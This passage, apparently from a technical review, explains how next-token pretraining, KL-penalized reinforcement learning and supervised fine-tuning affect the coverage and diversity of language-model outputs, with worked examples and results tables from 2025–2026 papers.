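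Here $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor and $c$ is a fixed number. $R(\alpha)$ measures how flexible the family is. It is the smallest number of reference distributions such that every model in the family matches at least one of them to within $\alpha$ in log-probability on every answer. A flexible family needs many references, especially when $\alpha$ is small.

The part with $\varepsilon$ measures flexibility at fine precision, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The other part covers cases like the coin that never showed heads. It doesn't shrink in proportion to $1/\log N$, but it counts only coarse differences between models. Answer length doesn't appear explicitly, but it can enter through $R$. In one basic family, with a fixed number of adjustable weights, it enters only through a logarithm.

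The proof relies on the large increase in log loss when a model gives an answer far too little probability. For example, if a model gives 500 of 10,000 training answers probabilities that are 1,000 times too low, each of the 500 adds $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, to its loss relative to the true distribution, for a total of about 3,450 nats. Spreading the freed probability over the other 9,500 answers lowers the loss by only about 490 nats. The model could offset the rest only by fitting chance patterns in the sample, and the flexibility of the model family limits how far it can do that. A model that gives much of the data far too little probability is therefore unlikely to have the lowest training loss.

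For richer models, a further theorem replaces length with what *The Coverage Principle* calls inherent variance, which roughly counts the tokens where several continuations were plausible. Most tokens are nearly certain given what precedes them, so a long proof with only a few real choices may be about as hard to cover as a much shorter text.

An experiment with small transformers is consistent with the theorem. The models learned to find routes through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs only one route was possible, while the others followed harder patterns that the models could not learn from the available data. After training, the KL divergence was proportional to the length of the route, but the coverage profile was about the same at all three lengths. The hard graphs produced large log-ratios that dominated the mean but could add at most 6 percentage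 points to the tail probability.

None of this gives a number for a real language model, because nobody knows $R$ for a large transformer in a usable form, and measures of this kind tend to overstate how much data a neural network needs. The theorem explains why next-token prediction can preserve rare answers even when its loss on long texts looks poor, but it doesn't show that any particular base model has preserved them.

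### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

A second graph experiment in *The Coverage Principle* produced the opposite pattern. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes. In two of these layers, both an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node led onward, so there were four valid routes, but the training data included only one of them for each graph. In 90% of graphs, that route took the even node in even-numbered layers and the odd node in odd-numbered layers. In the other 10%, it did the reverse. A feature of the whole graph determined which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the model to learn.

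The model was pretrained on a broader mixture with equal shares of both rules, then fine-tuned for 50,000 steps on the 90/10 mixture. During fine-tuning, its KL divergence kept falling, but coverage was best partway through and then worsened as the model put less probability on the rarer rule to fit the common one. Each batch contained fresh graphs, so the model was not memorizing a small dataset. Although coverage worsened during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, both phases used the same next-token loss.

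A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model has learned both candidate routes but cannot determine which rule applies. It can split its probability evenly between them or match the 90/10 mixture.

| | Even split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the data (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_5$ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Right in one draw | 50% | 82% |
| Right within 5 draws | 96.9% | 94.1% |
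| Right within 10 draws | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 90/10 split is the best prediction for a model that cannot tell the graphs apart. It gives far more correct first answers and has half the KL divergence, but it is worse for anyone who can draw five or ten times and check the results. The loss is working as intended in this example. The split does worse over repeated draws because the network cannot learn to distinguish the graphs and the loss doesn't measure success over several draws.

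Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, found a similar conflict on graphs with eight valid routes and tested a remedy on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. On the graphs, standard SFT had the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1, but three variants that stopped training on examples the model had already fitted had much higher pass@8. For Olmo 3, the researchers skipped the training answers whose loss had fallen most since training began. This raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training set and benchmark, by up to 17 percentage points, while pass@1 rose in some cases and fell in others.

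They then gave five pairs of these models the same RL training. In all five, the model with the filtered SFT ended with the higher pass@1, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In one pair, tested on basic Python problems, the filtered model initially scored lower at pass@1 (51.4% against 53.0%) but higher at pass@16 (78.8% against 74.7%). After RL, it scored higher at pass@1 (73.5% against 69.6%). This is good evidence that standard training can leave a model less suited to repeated sampling and RL. But it comes from SFT on mathematics and code, so it doesn't show that the loss is as misleading during pretraining.

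Robot controllers show the same pattern, but for a different reason. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained controllers to imitate demonstrations and measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts from the same starting position succeeded. For large $k$, this success rate peaked early in training and then declined, while the average success rate of single attempts kept rising or held steady. As training continued, the robot became more reliable from starting positions it already handled well and stopped succeeding from harder ones where it had occasionally succeeded before.

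Sun and colleagues attribute this narrowing to overfitting. Two controllers trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations first became more alike, then diverged as each fitted its own set more closely. Language models usually make about one pass through their pretraining corpus, so overfitting is less likely to cause narrowing during pretraining.

### Remedies: normalized gradients and tournaments

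The main theorem concerns the model with the lowest training loss, but developers train models through many small updates. *The Coverage Principle* shows that the simplest update rule, stochastic gradient descent, can bring back the dependence on answer length. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with the length of the answer, so the steps must be small to keep training stable, but the model then learns little from other prompts.

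Gradient normalization divides each batch's gradient by its own size plus a small constant, so no single batch can force the steps to be tiny for all the others. In a simplified language model with fixed features and adjustable weights, this removes the dependence on length. Adam, the optimizer used to train many language models, also rescales gradients, and *The Coverage Principle* speculates that it may have a similar benefit.

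Another remedy is to choose among saved checkpoints by tournament, instead of choosing the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text, as developers normally do. Developers compare every pair of checkpoints and, for each checkpoint in the pair, count the held-out answers to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count across all its pairs, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins. In the two-route calculation with $N=5$, the even split gives five times as much probability as the 90/10 split to 10% of the answers, while the 90/10 split never gives five times as much as the even split. The tournament therefore selects the even split, whereas cross-entropy selects the 90/10 split.

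This method uses only the checkpoints' own probabilities, not the true distribution, which nobody knows for real text. In the graph experiment, it selected checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. Trying it on large base models would take little compute, since it requires no new training.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the training data already contains good answers. If a certain kind of answer hardly ever appears in the data, even a model that fits the data perfectly will rarely produce it. An imperfect fit can also lose correct answers that are in the data. Suppose 10% of the answers in the data are correct and the model gives far too little probability to 1% of all answers. In the worst case, all of those are correct, and they make up a tenth of the correct answers, which the model is then very unlikely to produce.

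The main theorem also assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is almost certainly false for real web text. Without this assumption, coverage may depend on the KL divergence of the best model available, which could bring the length problem back. *The Coverage Principle* proves better results for families in which any blend of two models is also in the family, but neural networks of a fixed size do not generally have this property. Coverage got worse in the experiment with two rules, where the assumption failed because the network could not learn the feature that separated them.

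Good coverage in the base model is enough for best-of-N, but not for every kind of RL. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best answer. They proved that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind common RL methods, can still drive that answer's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. This single-prompt example is extreme, but it rules out a general guarantee that RL will use the coverage that pretraining provides.

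RL also does not always need good coverage at the start. Coverage matters most when the reward is all or nothing. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one film quotation. When only the exact quotation earned a reward, a model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after a slow start, but a smaller model with about a 0.5% chance never did. When similar strings earned partial credit, RL could teach the quotation even to models that had almost no chance of producing it at first.

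The theory is also hard to test on real text because the profile depends on the true probability of each answer. Researchers such as Malladi and colleagues therefore use pass@k with a large $k$ as a substitute. Some papers, including *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), measure coverage by pass@k itself, where higher is better. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that pass@k overstates what a base model can do on tasks where it can guess if only final answers are checked, and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of its successes.

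### Reachable answers and typical answers

A model can have good coverage and still produce outputs with little diversity. In the earlier example, 70% of the stories are set in lighthouses, 20% in villages and 10% in stations. A model that gives these settings probabilities of 96%, 2.6% and 1.4% doesn't underestimate any of them by a factor of 8 or more, so its coverage profile is zero from $N=8$ upwards, the range that the main theorem addresses. Yet ten samples will all be lighthouse stories 66% of the time. Users can still get a station story by sampling enough times, but most will never see one. The effective number of settings is 1.2, compared with 2.2 in the data.

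Older results in statistics are more informative about typical samples. They bound the Hellinger distance between the distributions of the model and the text. This distance compares the square roots of their probabilities and is small only if the distributions nearly coincide. For the model with the lowest training loss, the bound is roughly the $\varepsilon$ part of the main theorem without the factor of $1/\log N$, and it doesn't depend explicitly on length either. Under the theorem's assumptions, enough data therefore brings the variety of a model's typical samples close to that of the text, and also makes rare answers obtainable by sampling.

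A model can have good coverage without output diversity. In the experiment with two rules, each graph had exactly one route in the data, so a model that learned to recognize the rule would have perfect coverage and no output diversity.

Finally, the profile treats every wording as a separate answer. A model might give one phrasing of an argument a thousandth of the probability it should have and still often make the same argument in other words. *The Coverage Principle* defines a version for reasoning tasks that counts only final answers and never shows a larger loss than the original. The paper leaves a version based on meaning to future work, so for essays and stories the theory cannot yet distinguish a model that has lost some phrasings from one that has lost the ideas behind them.

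## Why post-training narrows the range

Even a base model that covers every good answer can lose much of that range in post-training. The loss comes partly from the objective that reinforcement learning (RL) maximizes and partly from the human ratings and example answers that developers train on.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

RL raises the average reward of a model's answers, and the usual KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

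$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, multiply each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

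Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

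Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With $\beta=0.05$, the reward gap multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, so the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. The table shows the results for other values of $\beta$ and for when the less common answer has the higher reward.

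| $\beta$ | Common answer scores 1.0, rarer one 0.9 | Common answer scores 0.9, rarer one 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.17 and 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997 and 0.00003 | 0.00007 and 0.99993 |

When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can thus shift almost all the probability to one answer, even one that was formerly rare. The effect of the reward depends only on the size of the gap relative to $\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 0.05, for example, means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

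If two answers have equal rewards, both get the same multiplier, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose a model solves a maths problem by a common method 45% of the time, by a rare method 3% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. With a weak penalty, the wrong answers nearly disappear and the two methods rise to about 94% and 6%. The common method is still 15 times as likely as the rare one, whatever the value of $\beta$. An answer that pretraining made rare therefore stays rare relative to answers with the same reward, unless supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already changed the ratio.

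### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from this formula that a perfectly executed training run would often produce low diversity. They describe $\beta=0.001$ as a common setting. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. More data, more compute or a better optimizer would only bring the model closer to this outcome.

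*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict the previous result. Multiplying a positive probability by a positive number never gives zero, so every answer the starting model could produce remains possible. The two results are compatible because they define collapse differently. In practice, an answer with one chance in $10^{43}$ will almost never be sampled, even though it remains possible.

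When good answers earn equal rewards, the best policy preserves their relative frequencies. This explains why RL doesn't add variety among them, but not why it would remove any, so the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title. GX-Chen and colleagues still count preserving these frequencies as a failure, because they call a solution diverse only if it gives high probability to all high-reward answers.

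Training can also reduce diversity more than the formula predicts. In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1.0 for both. The best policy would keep the starting model's odds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model produced more often, but the formula can't explain why any settled on 2. Training probably amplified chance differences between early samples.

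*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward, an effect that the KL penalty only counteracts. This is most relevant to recipes without a penalty, such as Olmo 3's. When the penalty's weight $\beta$ is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and any split between tied answers is equally good, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes rare outcomes more valuable. Probabilities then become proportional to rewards, so outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47.

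Reversing the KL penalty might seem a simpler remedy, since KL from the starting model to the trained one heavily penalizes dropped answers. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction matters less than the rewards, the starting probabilities and the strength of the penalty. Their formula for the reversed penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-answer example with $\beta=0.05$, this gives 0.85 and 0.15 instead of 0.92 and 0.08, which is a modest difference. At $\beta=0.001$, both penalties make typical samples nearly identical, but the reversed one leaves the second answer a probability of 0.4%. That is enough for it to appear in a few hundred samples, so the direction may matter more for coverage than for everyday variety.

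### A remedy that changes the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to choose the desired distribution first and then adjust the rewards to produce it. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold for good answers. Among the sampled answers above it, the one that the starting model finds most likely becomes the anchor, $z$. Every other good answer $y$ gets the reward

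$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\,\big(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\big)$$

The extra reward exactly offsets the anchor's higher starting probability. With a threshold of 0.8 in the two-answer example, the second answer's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.02, and the best policy gives each answer a probability of one half. However, training then ignores differences in quality above the threshold. The method also equalizes the probabilities of texts rather than meanings, so an idea with many possible wordings would still get more probability than one with few.

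In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often. The evidence from open-ended chat is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real user prompts with two ordinary RL algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and with MARA under each KL direction.

| Training | Reward on new prompts | Functionally distinct answers | Mean embedding distance |
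|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so ordinary RL caused no clear loss on that measure, and only MARA with reversed KL shows much sign of a gain. Neither version of MARA recovered the starting model's variety as measured by embedding distance. The strongest argument for MARA here is that it raised the reward on new prompts without making the answers much more alike.

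### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward usually comes from people's judgments, and people may like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for its prompting method, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily read text to be truer and better. In their model, a rater's reward is the answer's real usefulness plus a bonus for text that a base model finds likely:

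$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ therefore raises the base distribution to a power above one. With $\alpha=\beta$ the power is 2. If two answers are equally useful, base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. The effect is like lowering the temperature to 0.5, except that it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens. This turns a mild preference from pretraining into a strong one, which doesn't happen when rewards are exactly equal. It would happen even with a flawless reward model, since a perfect copy of the raters' preferences includes their bias.

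To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether people tended to rate the answer with the higher average log-probability per token as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in log-probability to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Across all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

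In a further check on four preference datasets, five other base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the check did not hold correctness constant, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If the clearer, better-organized answer is also more probable, part of the estimated $\alpha$ may reflect raters' good judgment rather than a preference for familiar text. HelpSteer also contains mostly ordinary assistant questions, whereas the theory matters most for stories, jokes and other tasks with many equally good answers.

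The estimate is also weak evidence of how strong the sharpening is. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly as $\alpha$. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, doing so would give a power of 12.4, which would remove nearly all variety. Adjusting for length gives a power of only about 1.06 for answers of 200 tokens. Developers may also rescale their rewards, which would change the power again. The results support a bias in the predicted direction, but they don't show that it causes most of the diversity loss in real models.

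AI judges could pass on a similar preference when developers use them to rate answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging. This counts against a possible feedback loop in which each round of post-training produces judges that favour typical text more strongly.

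### Fine-tuning copies the spread of its examples

SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining rather than maximizing a reward, so in the ideal case the model takes on the diversity of the example answers. If every example story is set in a lighthouse, a model that fits the examples perfectly writes only lighthouse stories. Springer and colleagues attribute the narrowing in SFT to low-entropy example data that displaces the wider distribution from pretraining. This fits what Karouzos and colleagues observed in Olmo 3, where diversity fell after SFT on answers from two models and partly recovered after SFT on a broader mix.

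Low diversity is a fault only relative to some target, and a model can also be more varied than the target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two answers from a model agree by the same chance for people. The result, called the collision ratio, is above 1 when the model is too narrow and below 1 when it is too varied.

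Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so two draws agree 58% of the time. If people split evenly between the answers, two people agree 50% of the time, and the model is too narrow because its agreement rate is 1.16 times theirs. If people split 90 to 10, they agree 82% of the time, and the same model is too varied, with a ratio of 0.71.

Small training sets tend to push the ratio up. When people split evenly between two answers, some samples will lean towards one and some towards the other. Models fitted to these samples might give the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, or the reverse. The models are right on average, but each one repeats itself more than people do. A starting distribution that is too flat can offset this effect. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started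 from random weights were too varied with the least data and mostly too narrow with more.

They also proved that the error shrinks as the fit improves. If $C(p)$ is the chance of agreement for people and $C(q)$ the chance for the model, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1. The bound is useful for multiple-choice answers but not for long texts, because it no longer restricts the gap once the total KL reaches 1 nat.

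In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the listed options. The table shows the median collision ratio before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the largest training set, as a range across the three surveys.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
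| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level of variety on every survey. With fewer examples, fine-tuning sometimes moved a model further from that level. The smaller Qwen model began close to the human level on the General Social Survey, but the ratio of its variety to people's rose as high as 2.22 before falling again. A model could match the human level of variety while spreading its probability over the wrong options, but the distance between the models' and people's answer distributions also fell sharply.

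Skobelev and colleagues had two Qwen models and two Gemma models each write 32 programs per programming problem, then compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. At first, the Qwen models' programs were too varied and the Gemma models' too similar, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches the variety of the human solutions. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards 1.

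These results are good evidence that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model, but they don't show that ordinary SFT will preserve variety. The survey data contained many people's answers to each question, while an assistant's training set often has one answer per prompt, frequently written by another model. If those answers are narrow, training on more of them would probably make the model narrower too.

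### Keeping variety by changing post-training

Developers who can't collect more varied examples can change the loss instead. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, blame the narrowing on two problems: the model neglects rare patterns in the examples, and it forgets what it learned in pretraining. Their tempered focal (TOFU) loss has a part for each. If $p$ is the model's probability for the correct token, the loss is

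$$L=-g(p)\,T\log p^{(T)},\qquad g(p)=(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

The weight $g(p)$ gives more influence to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. With $\gamma=2$, it is 0.03 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.22 for one with probability 0.1. It falls slightly at 0.01, so the hardest tokens, which may be errors, don't dominate.

The other part, tempering, calculates the loss at a temperature $T$ below 1. When $T$ is 0.5, the loss treats a token with probability 0.7 and one rival at 0.3 as if its probability were 0.84, so training eases off before the model becomes very confident. Sampling then uses the original, less extreme probabilities. At this $T$, if training with tempering alone reached a perfect fit, the result would be the same as ordinary SFT sampled at a temperature of 2. Real fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit, but a higher sampling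 temperature may still provide some of the same added variety.

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned several models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. The results below are for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on short open-ended instructions. Lower self-BLEU means more varied wording. An AI judge rated quality out of 5.

| Training | Self-BLEU (out of 100) | Quality |
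|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Rare-token weighting only | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Tempering only | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Each part removed much of the repetition, and combining them removed more, though quality fell slightly. TOFU also produced the most distinct answers on *NoveltyBench*, so the gain isn't limited to wording. On the MinervaMath problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model found a correct answer within its allotted attempts 38.6% of the time, compared with 30.9% after ordinary SFT, while its average success rate hardly changed. On GSM8K, coverage rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but average success fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko did not test whether the added variety persists after RL.

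*Mode-conditioned* RL rewards variety directly. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a single model receives each prompt six times, with a system prompt that assigns it a role from 1 to 6 and gives no further description. The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i=\lambda_q Q_i+\lambda_d G_i D_i-\text{penalties}$$

$Q_i$ is a quality score and $D_i$ is the embedding distance to the nearest of the other five answers. $G_i$ is 1 if the answer passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise, so bad answers get no reward for being unusual. The threshold depends on how well the original model did on the same prompt. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting. When the prompt contains no role, the model is meant to give its usual single answer.

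An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way, with its reasoning switched off, named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18 before training. On open-ended chat queries, the mean embedding distance between its answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while the best competing training method reached 0.27. Assigning roles to the untrained model raised diversity much less, so the role prompts alone don't explain the gain. But these figures compare answers given under different role prompts, and they don't measure how much the answers vary when someone repeats the same prompt.

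The gains were uneven too. Ideas for scientific papers became only slightly more varied, with the distance rising from 0.16 to 0.18. With reasoning switched on, the distance on *NoveltyBench* prompts rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4. Some of that variety probably came from worse answers, despite the quality threshold.

One example also shows how repetition can shift from the choice of book to the wording of the titles. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but they included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which all have "night" in the title.

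*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports a similar problem in stories. A model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening, patterns that word counts and embeddings can easily miss. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. Neither Klypa and Cherednichenko nor *Forty Shades of Blue* measured such patterns, so their methods could make stories differ in wording and subject while the plots remain much the same.

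## Experiments that change the pretraining objective

In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to directly testing whether pretraining affects the variety of a finished model's outputs. They trained models with five versions of the next-token loss, then gave them the same reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. The versions differ in how much probability they concentrate on the actual next token and how much they leave for alternatives. Concentrating probability made single attempts more accurate but had no clear effect on how many problems a model could solve in 64 attempts. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that concentration gives RL a better starting point.

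### Cross-entropy as a reward

Cross-entropy can be written as a one-step RL problem. Suppose the model draws a token $a$ from its own probabilities $p$ and receives a reward $r(a)$. The average update to its weights is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log p(a)$$

where $\nabla\log p(a)$ is the direction of change that raises the log-probability of $a$ fastest. If the reward is $1/p(x)$ for the true next token $x$ and zero for every other token, the probability cancels and the sum becomes $\nabla\log p(x)$. This is exactly the update that cross-entropy produces. A model that gives the true token a probability of 0.1 would draw it one time in ten and earn a reward of 10 each time, so the average push is the same as for a certain draw with a reward of 1. Wrong tokens receive no explicit penalty and lose probability only because the total has to stay at one.

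In this form, researchers can adjust the reward for the true token separately from the rewards for wrong ones. For the true token, Wu and colleagues use

$$r(x)=\left(\frac{1}{p(x)}\right)^{(1-p(x))^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is an exponent and has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. At $\beta=0$ the formula gives ordinary cross-entropy. Multiplying the reward by $p$ shows how much each true token counts compared with ordinary training:

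$$w(p)=p^{\,1-(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

The experiments use $\beta=-0.25$, which sharpens the model's distribution, and $\beta=0.5$, which flattens it. At $p=0.5$, the sharpening loss has a weight of $0.5^{\,1-1.189}$, or 1.14, and the flattening loss $0.5^{\,1-0.707}$, or 0.82.

| Probability of the true token | Weight, sharper loss | Weight, flatter loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
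| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Both losses weight very unlikely and nearly certain tokens almost as cross-entropy does. They differ from it most, though still modestly, on tokens of intermediate probability. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels any constant factor in the loss, so the effect on training depends mainly on how the weight varies from token to token.

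### Rewards for wrong tokens

The other two versions keep the usual reward for the true token but change the rewards for some wrong ones. One, called the "tail penalty" here, gives a reward of −0.1 to every wrong token outside the model's 100 most likely tokens, which lowers the probability of implausible continuations. The other, the "near-miss reward", gives +0.1 to every wrong token inside the top 100, which preserves some probability for plausible alternatives.

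Wu and colleagues label these two versions inconsistently. When they introduce the method, they say the tail penalty concentrates the distribution on its most likely tokens. In the results, they describe the same setting as "maintaining high local entropy", then list it among the strategies that promote precision. The high-entropy label doesn't fit the formula, which does promote precision. This inconsistency makes it unclear which loss they mean when they report that "local high-entropy configurations" kept their entropy during RL.

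To calculate how far each loss moves the ideal model, suppose again that a phrase in the corpus continues with "lighthouse" 70% of the time, "village" 20% and "station" 10%. If the model could set these probabilities freely, training would settle where the average update is zero. For the sharper and flatter losses, that happens when each probability is proportional to the token's share of the data times its weight.

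| Loss | Lighthouse | Village | Station | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.802 |
| Sharper | 0.709 | 0.196 | 0.095 | 0.787 |
| Flatter | 0.698 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.807 |
| Near-miss reward | 0.689 | 0.207 | 0.105 | 0.819 |

The tail penalty doesn't affect these three words, since all three rank in the top 100. Two equally common continuations would keep equal probabilities under all the losses. So none of the losses forces a well-fitted model to drop real alternatives, and the terms "diversity" and "precision" overstate such small shifts. The effect could be larger in practice, though, because a long answer contains many choices and real networks don't reach the ideal fit.

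### Before reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 500 billion tokens of mostly general text. Two are ordinary networks with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The other three have 5, 10 and 20 billion parameters but use only 0.3, 0.5 and 1 billion of them for each token. The researchers then mid-trained the 4-, 10- and 20-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens, with much more reasoning material. Each model used the same loss function in both stages, so the effects of pretraining and mid-training can't be separated in the later results.

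Perplexity reached similarly low values for all five losses. Wu and colleagues report that entropy was clearly lower with the sharper loss and higher with the flatter one, but they plot both measures without giving exact figures.

They do report pass@64, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, estimated from 128 samples at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The table shows averages across four mathematics benchmarks.

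| Model and stage | Cross-entropy | Sharper | Flatter | Tail penalty | Near-miss reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, pretraining | 31.4 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| 4 billion, pretraining | 42.1 | 41.7 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 5 billion, pretraining | 39.8 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 37.7 |
| 10 billion, pretraining | 45.0 | 44.5 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 44.1 |
| 20 billion, pretraining | 50.2 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
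| 4 billion, mid-training | 55.9 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| 10 billion, mid-training | 55.7 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
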